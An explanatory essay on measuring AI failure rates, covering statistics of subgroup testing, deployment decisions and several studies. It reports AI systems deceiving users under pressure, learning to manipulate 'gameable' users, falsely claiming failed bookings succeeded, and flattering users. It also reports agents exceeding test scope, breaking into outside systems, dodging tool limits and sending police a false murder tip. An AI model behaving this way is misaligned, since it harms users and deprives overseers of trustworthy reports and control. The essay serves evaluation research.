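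Translation can create false gaps between languages or hide real ones. When experts corrected the machine translations in *HealMed*, measured accuracy in Zulu shifted by an average of 5.8 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. A translated prompt may also not test the same thing as the original. In the exercise by Vij and colleagues, the Cantonese reviewers worked with Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired, so a request to copy the poem was no longer a request to break the law.

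AI graders can also be less accurate in some languages. *HealMed* had doctors and a language model grade the same 45 answers in each of three languages. The doctors gave the Japanese answers an average of 4.68 out of 5 and the Thai answers 3.84, while the model gave them 3.93 and 3.85. The model's scores barely reflected the gap in the doctors' scores, although different doctors graded each language and some may have been stricter. In the government test, the AI grader and human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, which is more than the typical gap between languages. In these disagreements, the grader had often accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

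A model can also look safe on safety tests because it is incompetent. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that basic failures of grammar can be mistaken for safety in tests with free-form answers. A garbled reply to a request for bomb-making instructions does no harm, but it isn't a refusal, and a more capable model might answer the request. Testers should therefore count refusals and unusable answers separately.

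### How 50 cases can mislead

Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts overall. A tester tries 50 prompts from one group and finds 10 failures, a rate of 20%. If the group's true rate is also 10%, the chance of finding at least 10 failures is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.025, summing over k from 10 to 50.

A chance of one in 40 would be fairly good evidence of a real gap if the tester had looked only at this group. But if the tester looked at 20 groups of 50 prompts, and the true rate was 10% in all of them, the chance of at least one showing a rate of 20% or more is 1 − 0.9755²⁰, or about 39%.

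Poole-Dayan and colleagues compare scores with and without an introduction 96 times in their tables on education and country, and mark a difference as significant if it had less than a 10% chance of arising at random. About ten comparisons would pass that test even if the introductions had no effect. Claude's fall from 95.6% to 69.3% on 1,000 questions is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the differences of two or three points may be chance results.

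The safety results from *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* are strong evidence that unsafe answers are less likely in English than in the other languages tested, but much weaker evidence about any single language. All 35 unsafe answers were outside English. The chance of that would be about one in 800 if unsafe answers were equally likely in every language, treating the answers as independent. Tagalog had five unsafe answers and English none, which would happen about 3% of the time if the two were equally safe. The highest rate, 24% for one type of prompt in Yoruba, comes from six answers out of 25, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 43%. No Yoruba speaker had checked those six answers.

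Small groups can still provide good evidence when the model rarely fails elsewhere. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a model that found 98% of 643 hip fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. That is about three more missed fractures than expected at the overall rate, but the difference was statistically significant.

A tester who checks many groups can require stronger evidence for each. The Bonferroni correction, a common method, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of groups. With 20 groups of 50 prompts and an overall failure rate of 10%, a group would then need at least 13 failures to count as worse than average. But a group with a true failure rate of 20% would reach 13 only about 19% of the time, so the tester would usually miss it.

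As with suspected weak spots, it is usually better to test the worst-looking groups again on new prompts. If a group's true failure rate is 10%, the chance of seeing a rate of 20% or more in 200 new prompts is less than one in 10,000. If the true rate is 20%, the new test will probably show a rate close to 20%.

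## Is dishonest behaviour concentrated too?

Dishonest behaviour is also uneven. In real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, flattery is several times more common on some topics than on others, and in tests many models deceive far more often under pressure. Researchers designed one experiment to see whether a model could learn to manipulate only susceptible users. It did, manipulating a susceptible 2% of simulated users while treating the rest well.

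For measurement purposes, a model is dishonest if it states something that its own reasoning or other answers contradict, misreports what it has done, or flatters a user against the facts. A false statement is an honest error if the model shows no sign of recognising that it is false. Suppose a model says it has booked a hotel when it hasn't. The statement is an honest error if the model misread the confirmation, but dishonest if the booking system reported a failure and the model's reasoning mentions that failure.

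To tell the two apart, a tester needs evidence of what the model knew. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, a test in which models act as customer-service agents for companies that want to avoid paying. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund. The main analysis includes only cases where it answered correctly. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares what an agent reports with the information it received, such as error messages from its tools. This method is easier to apply, but it could count an agent as deceptive when the agent had only overlooked a message during a long task.

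### Learning to manipulate 2% of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score. The scores came from users simulated by another language model. These users talked to the model as if to a therapist, about problems such as gambling, drug use and violence. Most rated good advice highly, but the others, whom the paper calls gameable, gave high ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour.

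The model could see a note about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave the rest appropriate advice. In one example, a chef says he has been shouting at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. The model suggests exploring the causes of his stress when the note describes him as independent, but tells him that his staff and family are weak and his wife should be more submissive when it describes him as gullible.

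In each round of training, the model talked to many simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then adjusted the model to make the replies in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and those in the bottom sixteenth less likely.

Some invented ratings show why this rewards targeting. Suppose gameable users give harmful encouragement a 9 and good advice a 5, while other users give them a 2 and an 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

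| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful behaviour | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users' harmful behaviour | 8.02 |

Targeting gameable users raises the average rating by only 0.08 points, but training works on individual conversations. In a conversation with a gameable user, harmful encouragement earns 4 extra points, however rare such users are. The model can see the note describing the user, so it can learn to give the harmful reply only to users described as gullible and avoid low ratings from the other 98%.

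This works only if the model can tell which users are gameable. With the same invented ratings, harmful encouragement raises the expected rating when the chance that the user is gameable is above 60%. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be about 74 times as common among them as among other users to raise that chance to 60%. If half of users are gameable, the clue needs to be only 1.5 times as common.

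The notes in the main experiment were very clear clues to which users were gameable. Williams and colleagues also tried other clues, but only when half of the users were gameable. When the only difference between the two groups was the user's favourite colour, the model learned to go by that. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out who was gameable from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. It is less clear that a model could pick out gameable users from such weak evidence if they made up only 2% of users.

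### Why tests and remedies missed it

Even a test on a representative sample of users could easily miss this kind of targeting. Suppose a model flatters 10% of users before training, and afterwards flatters every gameable user and still 10% of the rest. If 2% of users are gameable, the overall rate rises to 11.8%. With 1,000 users tested before training and 1,000 after, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so a rise of 1.8 points could well be chance.

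Standard tests did even worse, because they didn't include the notes that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues used two tests of flattery and one of toxic language, on which higher scores are worse:

| Model | Flattery in answers | Flattery in feedback on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
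| Trained with all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Trained with safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

One attempted remedy was to mix safety examples into the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a separate experiment, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users tended to give low ratings if it admitted the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, and to talk users out of booking when trained with it. For example, it told one user that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a festival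 pass.

The filter failed in two ways. In the booking experiment, it let many manipulative conversations through, although its instructions specifically described hiding errors as deception. In the therapy experiment, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

All of this happened in simulation. Williams and colleagues tested whether such manipulation can emerge and didn't estimate how common it is in real products. Training on simulated feedback also produced harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models (up to 27 billion parameters), so the problem isn't limited to Llama.

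### How pressure changes the rate

A model that is honest on ordinary tasks may deceive under pressure. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models software tasks with impossible or conflicting demands, such as using a limited set of tests to prove that a system has no defects. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering. An answer counted as deceptive if the model identified the problem in its reasoning but presented the task as achievable in its answer. If it missed the problem, the answer counted as a mistake, which happened only 2% of the time on the neutral tasks.

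Each task also had a version that promised a reward and one that threatened bad consequences for failure. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers:

| Model | Neutral | Reward | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.8 | 45.8 | 60.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.5 | 49.2 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 93.3 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97.5 |
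| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.8 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| All seven | 49.9 | 55.6 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.5's dishonesty was highly concentrated, with 66 of its 76 deceptive answers given under pressure. When one neutral prompt asked it to prove that a system had no defects, it explained that the tests couldn't show this. Under pressure, it redefined "zero-defect launch" as a release with no open defects serious enough to block it, then concluded that the system qualified. Gemini deceived almost everywhere, so its dishonesty was not concentrated.

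The stage of a software project mattered less. Averaged over all models and conditions, the deception rate ranged from 43% for writing code to 65% for system design. System design made up a sixth of the tasks and produced 19% of the deceptive answers, only slightly more than an even share. The overall rates in Chinese and English were within two percentage points of each other, although Qwen's was 13 points higher in English.

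The benchmark also tests whether models will help a user deceive somebody else, such as by writing a report that a failed software release succeeded. This is a separate problem from misleading the user. Rewards and pressure did not significantly change how often models helped with these requests, on average.

Xu and colleagues found even larger changes in a test of nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. One version of each task was neutral, and the other added pressure, an incentive, a conflict between goals or an opportunity to deceive unnoticed. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest rate of deception in the neutral version (3.1%) and the highest in the second version (99.6%). At those rates, if 5% of an agent's real tasks were like the second version and the rest were like the neutral one, that 5% would account for about 63% of its deception. Nobody has measured how often real tasks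 involve such conditions.

Deception rates also differed substantially between the eight areas of customer service that KnownLieBench covers, which include airline refunds and debt collection. Each area has only eight cases in which a lie could count, though, so the results for single areas are rough.

### Do models deceive more on hard questions?

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for deception when nothing in the prompt encouraged it. They gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. In some lists, a link in the chain was missing. They then asked about a shorter part of the chain that included the missing link.

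They call one of their measures the deceptive behaviour score. It is the probability that a model gets the long question wrong but the short one right, and they treat the short answer as a sign of what the model believes. Their deceptive intention score measures whether errors lean in one direction:

ρ = ln(accuracy when the chain is complete / accuracy when a link is missing)

For example, a model that is right on 95% of complete chains and 40% of broken ones has a score of 0.86. Wu and colleagues also asked each question in reverse, to cancel out any preference for the word "yes" or "no".

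Both scores generally rose as the chains got longer. Stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro began to give contradictory answers when the list had about 20 people, while the weaker Phi-4 began at five. On very long chains, the weaker models' scores fell again because they were mostly guessing.

This is good evidence of errors that depend on difficulty, but weak evidence of deception. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score is enough alone, and argue that high values of both are strong evidence of deception. But a model could get high values of both without deception if it checked short chains properly and assumed that long ones were complete. People make the same kind of mistake when they read a short document carefully and skim a long one.

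### Flattery in real conversations

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept the roughly 639,000 that came from different users. In about 38,000 of these, people wanted advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering, in 9% of the advice conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

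Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, so these rates imply that about a third of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships. The rate of sycophancy on all other topics combined was about 7%. Sycophancy was clearly concentrated, but much less than failures were in the school arithmetic tests. Three quarters of the relationship conversations showed no sycophancy.

Anthropic suggests that user pushback partly explains the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. But users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of others, and that difference is too small to explain much. If pushback always added nine percentage points, it would raise the relationship rate by only about half a point. Anthropic also suggests that Claude is influenced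 by hearing only one side of a dispute, which probably matters more.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the labels by judging whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic's staff checked a small number of the labels by hand. The grader didn't test whether Claude believed what it said, so some of these answers may show poor judgement rather than dishonesty. That is especially likely for spirituality, where there is often no agreed fact.

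The pattern can also change from one model to the next. When tested on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on invented conversations about relationships, but can't say how much of the improvement came from this.

### Conversations that weaken users' judgement

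In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a broader problem in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The most frequent cause of distorted beliefs was flattering agreement, for instance with a user's claim that the government was persecuting them.

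The rates differed greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, as did about 5% of conversations on health or society and culture. The rate was less than 1% for software, which made up about 40% of all use. These aren't rates of dishonesty, though, because a model that writes a user's messages to a partner may be taking over a personal decision without saying anything false.

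Problems were also more common when users seemed vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. This doesn't show that Claude treats vulnerable people differently. They may ask for help with different things, and a model can only confirm a delusion if the user has one. The same grader judged both the user's vulnerability and the model's behaviour, so a mistake in one judgement could affect the other.

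### Could a real model be targeting some users?

Anthropic's two analyses show that flattery and related problems are more common in some topics in real use, but they cover only one company's chatbot. The advice study kept one conversation per user, so it can't show whether the same people are flattered repeatedly. The evidence that models target certain users comes from simulation, and the software and customer-service tests used situations that researchers wrote to elicit deception.

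User ratings can favour potentially harmful conversations outside the simulation too. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to weaken their judgement. A developer who trains on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, but that model flattered users generally. Targeting particular users would also require the model to learn which ones respond well to harmful replies.

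Testers could check a real model for targeting by sending it the same request with different descriptions of the user, much as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did for accuracy. A large gap in honesty between users described as gullible and those described as independent would be strong evidence of targeting. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence against it, because the model might rely on a clue the testers didn't vary, like the favourite colours in the simulation.

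### Can graders recognise a lie?

Graders agree fairly well with people on lies that people can spot. Xu and colleagues' grader matched the majority view of five volunteers on 97 of 100 cases. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had concealed something. In the software test, the grader agreed with the final human labels on 46 of 50 answers to the impossible tasks. That 8% error rate is low enough to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 80%, but it could account for all the deception recorded for Claude Opus 4.8.

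The figures for real conversations need similar care. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their grader's ratings were within one level of a person's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This is a loose test, because a grader that rated every conversation mild would also be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 1,000 conversations, those false alarms alone would exceed the reported rate of 0.076%.

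A grader can also create a difference between users. In the therapy simulation, GPT-4o-mini often counted encouragement to overspend or overeat as harmful only if its input showed that the user was gullible. This could have exaggerated the gap between gullible and independent users. It doesn't explain the whole result, because harmful behaviour also emerged in the favourite-colour experiment, where the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

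Lies that leave no written evidence are the hardest to count. If a model notices that a task is impossible but leaves this out of its reasoning, the software test will record a mistake rather than dishonesty. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Graders may catch a false claim about a booking but miss an attempt to talk the user out of the booking. If so, dishonesty will seem concentrated where claims are easy to check. Testers can estimate this bias by adding known examples of both kinds to the transcripts and counting how many of each the grader finds.

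## When does an average mislead a decision to deploy?

A developer who picks the model with the lowest average error rate can end up with the one that does the most harm. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant for its staff, and 2% of their requests are questions about drug doses. Model C gets 10% of the dose questions wrong but fails on only 0.5% of requests overall. Model D fails on 1% of requests of every kind. The hospital reckons that a wrong dose costs 100 times as much as any other error. For every 100,000 requests, it can expect:

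| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 200 | 20 |
| Other errors | 300 | 980 |
| All errors | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total cost (one ordinary error = 1) | 20,300 | 2,980 |

Model C makes half as many errors but does about seven times as much harm. The hospital can choose between the models without a precise estimate of these harms, because model C is the worse choice whenever a wrong dose does more than about four times as much harm as another error.

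It may be able to use both models. If it can recognise dose questions and send them to model D, and send everything else to model C, it can expect 320 errors with a total cost of 2,300. That is better than either model alone, but no one could tell this from the two overall error rates.

A short formula shows what the error rate leaves out. Let p(x) be the failure probability on a prompt x, as before, and c(x) the average cost of a failure on that prompt. The expected cost per request is

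E[p(x)c(x)] = E[p(x)] × E[c(x)] + Cov(p(x), c(x))

The first term is the error rate multiplied by the harm a failure would cause on an average prompt. The second term, the covariance, is positive when the model fails more often on prompts where failure would cause more harm. It is zero for model D. For model C, the first term is 0.015 and the covariance is 0.188, so over 90% of the expected harm comes from the covariance, which the error rate doesn't measure.

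### When the test differs from real use

Model C's error rate would be 0.3% on a test with no dose questions and 5.2% in a pharmacy where half of all requests concern doses.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. The newsletter *mythos 5 just got released* reports Anthropic's own figure as less than 5% of sessions on average. Another tester, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. The first two figures count different things, tasks and sessions, but a biologist who saw only those figures would not expect the model to refuse nearly every biology question.

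The choice of what to count can change a rate by a factor of thousands. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company found the first three among about 141,000 security-test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is lower because the search covered far more transcripts, not because the models were safer. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

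### When one user meets the same failure repeatedly

The hospital can expect 200 wrong doses per 100,000 requests whether model C's errors are random or all concern a few drugs. Random errors will be spread among all the nurses, but if the errors all concern a few drugs, the nurses who work with those drugs will keep getting wrong answers, however often they retry.

Repetition therefore matters only if the harm isn't proportional to the number of errors. Ten wrong doses for one patient may well be more dangerous than one wrong dose for each of ten patients. But a mistake that happens every time is easier to notice and fix than one that happens at random, so concentrated failures may not last as long.

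A failure that is extremely rare overall can be common in a particular situation. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual security safeguards. For a decision to deploy a model in similar conditions, the 21% is more relevant than a rate averaged over all uses.

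### When a tiny rate meets a huge volume

A failure rate that looks negligible in a test can mean thousands of failures in use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions and attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01%. At a billion completions a day, a rate of 0.0002% would mean 2,000 dishonest completions daily.

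A completion is one output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a single task. If a task takes 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 2% of tasks include an attempt to get around a restriction. These bounds cover only the attempts that the monitoring detected. If it missed half of all attempts, the true rates could be twice as high.

High volume alone isn't a reason to reject a model, because it multiplies the benefits as well as the harms. If each request brings 10 cents of benefit and 1 cent of harm on average, the model is worth using at any scale. Volume changes the decision when the total number of failures could become unacceptable. A single failure may be too many if nobody can undo it, as with help in making a biological weapon. There may also be more failures than people can handle, as when a support team can deal with only 50 complaints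 a day.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is only partly a story about misleading averages, though it is often told as one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

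Before the release, OpenAI had run the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

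OpenAI judged the A/B test by aggregate measures, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and which of two answers users preferred. Suppose most users slightly prefer a warmer model, but it encourages one user in 1,000 to make a dangerous decision. The average rating will go up, and no one will be able to tell from it that the model harmed anyone.

A bigger problem was that none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic with users in general, so even comparing average rates before and after the update would probably have shown the change. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the change on too much focus on short-term feedback.

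Separate results for each group of users might not have helped, because people often approve of flattery, as the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied also suggest. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the training signals, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval.

Two other causes were unrelated to averages. OpenAI had tested several changes separately, and each looked beneficial, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also gave the testers' doubts too little weight. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considers this the biggest mistake, but it is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and a company that held back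 every update over vague doubts might release very little.

### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test in which it made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

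The tip did little direct damage. It never reached the police, who found it marked as spam in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A believable tip could have wasted detectives' time, raised a family's hopes or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

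The incident was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and used link shorteners to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) notes that Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which went through. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

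Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company's report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. So nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a rate. Even a known rate wouldn't show the cost of the false tip. If one such tip in 1,000 would mislead an investigation and do $1 million of damage, the average cost is at least $1,000 per tip. If the true chance is one in 100, the average is at least $10,000. There is no good evidence for either figure, and counting false tips wouldn't provide it. The cost also depends on how quickly somebody notices.

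A low failure rate on a different test wouldn't have given much warning. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on Anthropic's test of whether a model will resort to blackmail. But Anthropic thinks Haiku was only producing example content when it wrote the tip and wasn't trying to deceive anyone for a purpose. A test for scheming could easily miss that kind of carelessness.

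A rate would still help a developer decide what to do next. If a model submitted a false form once in ten million web page visits, a simple block on sensitive forms might be enough, but at once in 1,000 the developer would have good reason to keep the model off the live web. Anthropic has not published such a rate, but it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch this behaviour.

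### When the average is enough

The average error rate is the right summary when the total harm is the sum of the harm from each failure, each failure does about the same harm, and the test resembles real use. Suppose a company uses a model to read 100,000 invoices a day, and each mistake takes $2 of a clerk's time to correct. With an error rate of 1%, corrections cost about $2,000 a day. That total is the same whether the mistakes are scattered or all come from one supplier's invoices, as long as the mix of invoices stays the same.

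By the formula above, the error rate still ranks two models correctly when some errors cost more than others, if the covariance is zero for both models. Some invoices can be much more expensive to get wrong, as long as neither model is more or less likely to fail on them than on the rest.

People who check a model's work can bring a risky use closer to these conditions, because a mistake they catch takes only time to fix. *Key Findings* from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that tests agents, argues that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose output people review. It calls a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for an agent that handles customer service by itself. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on reviewers recognising the errors, and a nurse, for example, may overlook a wrong dose that seems plausible.

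Averages are also easier to estimate than failure rates on one kind of request. With 10,000 random requests, the hospital could measure model D's error rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. Only about 200 of those requests would be about doses, so the margin of error for model C's failure rate on them would be about four percentage points. That is enough to see that model C has a problem with doses, but if the hospital wanted separate figures for 50 drugs, it would have only about four questions on each.

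A single average on a fixed test is harder to manipulate than a long list of results, from which a developer can pick the most flattering. But a developer can still cut the error rate almost in half by adding enough trivial questions to double the size of the test. The average also depends on how refusals are scored. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, one that included the answers from the older model and one that counted every refusal as a failure. An average is therefore more trustworthy when the questions and scoring rules are fixed before the test.

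The comparison of models C and D also uses an average, but it averages cost instead of errors. It is an argument against treating all errors alike, and a hospital with reasonable cost estimates can weight each error by its cost. This works less well when a few extreme losses could dominate the total, because the average cost is then hard to estimate.

### How developers use rates in release decisions

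Developers publish failure rates as evidence for a release, but they also rely heavily on judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model in 2026, reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. The rate was 0% for the new model and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. This is strong evidence of improvement on this kind of task, but how confident we can be that the true rate is near zero depends on the number of attempts, and the rate could differ on other kinds of task.

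A model can fail less often in tests than an earlier model and still pose more risk. On one set of tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a total failure rate of 0.8%, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. Yet in its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the overall risk "Very low, but higher than for previous models". *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* suggests that this is because people give a more capable model more freedom and rely on it more, so its failures can do more damage even if there are fewer of them.

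Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public, a decision it attributes to the model's large increase in capabilities. It instead gave access to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. An average failure rate would be a poor guide to this decision, because much of the danger comes from what a person could do with a model that works as intended.

A result from one narrow area can also lead to changes before a release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of requests for help evading biological screening. An early version of the model rarely refused them when OpenAI had switched off its usual separate filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the test. Users might never have met the problem, because versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout,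 but those refusals had depended on the filters alone. Such requests are so rare in ordinary traffic that the overall refusal rate would hardly have differed between the two versions.

Some practitioners want results for individual groups to be a formal condition of release. Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, gives the example of a model with 94% accuracy overall but 61% for the customers who bring in the most revenue. Pandey recommends delaying a release if an important group's results get worse, even if the average holds steady. Applied literally, this would delay almost every release, since some groups will always look slightly worse by chance. A workable rule needs to set how far each group's results can fall before a release is delayed.

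OpenAI changed its release rules after the GPT-4o update. Its blocking evaluations, the tests that can stop a release, had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while it used tests of deception and false statements mainly to track progress. OpenAI now says it will treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to stop a release, and will act on testers' impressions even when A/B test results look good.

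## What changes when the same task is tried many times?

Trying again helps a user of model A, whose errors are random, but not a user of model B, which always fails on the same 1% of prompts. Researchers use two measures to describe the effect of repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Both are averages over tasks:

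pass@k = 1 − E[pᵏ]

pass^k = E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

Here p is the failure probability on a task. With a single attempt, both measures equal ordinary accuracy, or pass@1. For models A and B they are:

| Attempts (k) | Model A, pass@k | Model A, pass^k | Model B, pass@k | Model B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | over 99.999% | 96.1% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 90.4% | 99% | 99% |
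| 100 | over 99.999% | 36.6% | 99% | 99% |

The first measure is useful when someone can recognise a good answer, such as a programmer who can test every program the model writes. It also suits jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one success. The second measure is more relevant to an agent that handles the same request every day with nobody checking. Majority voting, which exposed the weak spots in the arithmetic tests, is a third case because it works only if the right answer is the most common one.

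A tester who takes exactly k answers per task can estimate pass^k as the share of tasks with no failures. With more than k answers per task, the standard method averages over every possible set of k answers. Suppose a model gets five out of six answers right and k is 4. Of the 15 ways to choose four answers, five leave out the wrong one, so the estimate for that task is one third. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%, but this shortcut tends to overestimate pass^k.

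### Why clustered errors narrow the gap

For a given error rate m, clustering raises pass^k and lowers pass@k. The proof takes one line. For two or more attempts, pᵏ and (1 − p)ᵏ are both convex, meaning that their graphs curve upwards, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

E[pᵏ] ≥ mᵏ and E[(1 − p)ᵏ] ≥ (1 − m)ᵏ

Therefore, pass@k is at most 1 − mᵏ, and pass^k is at least (1 − m)ᵏ. A model reaches both limits if it has the same failure probability on every task, like model A. At the other extreme, both measures equal 1 − m if the model either always succeeds or always fails on each task, like model B.

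The effect is easier to see with a higher error rate. Three hypothetical models each get half of their answers right. The first has a 50% chance of success on every task, so its pass@4 is about 94% and its pass^4 is about 6%. The second has success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, so its scores are 80% and 20%. The third always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so both of its scores are 50%.

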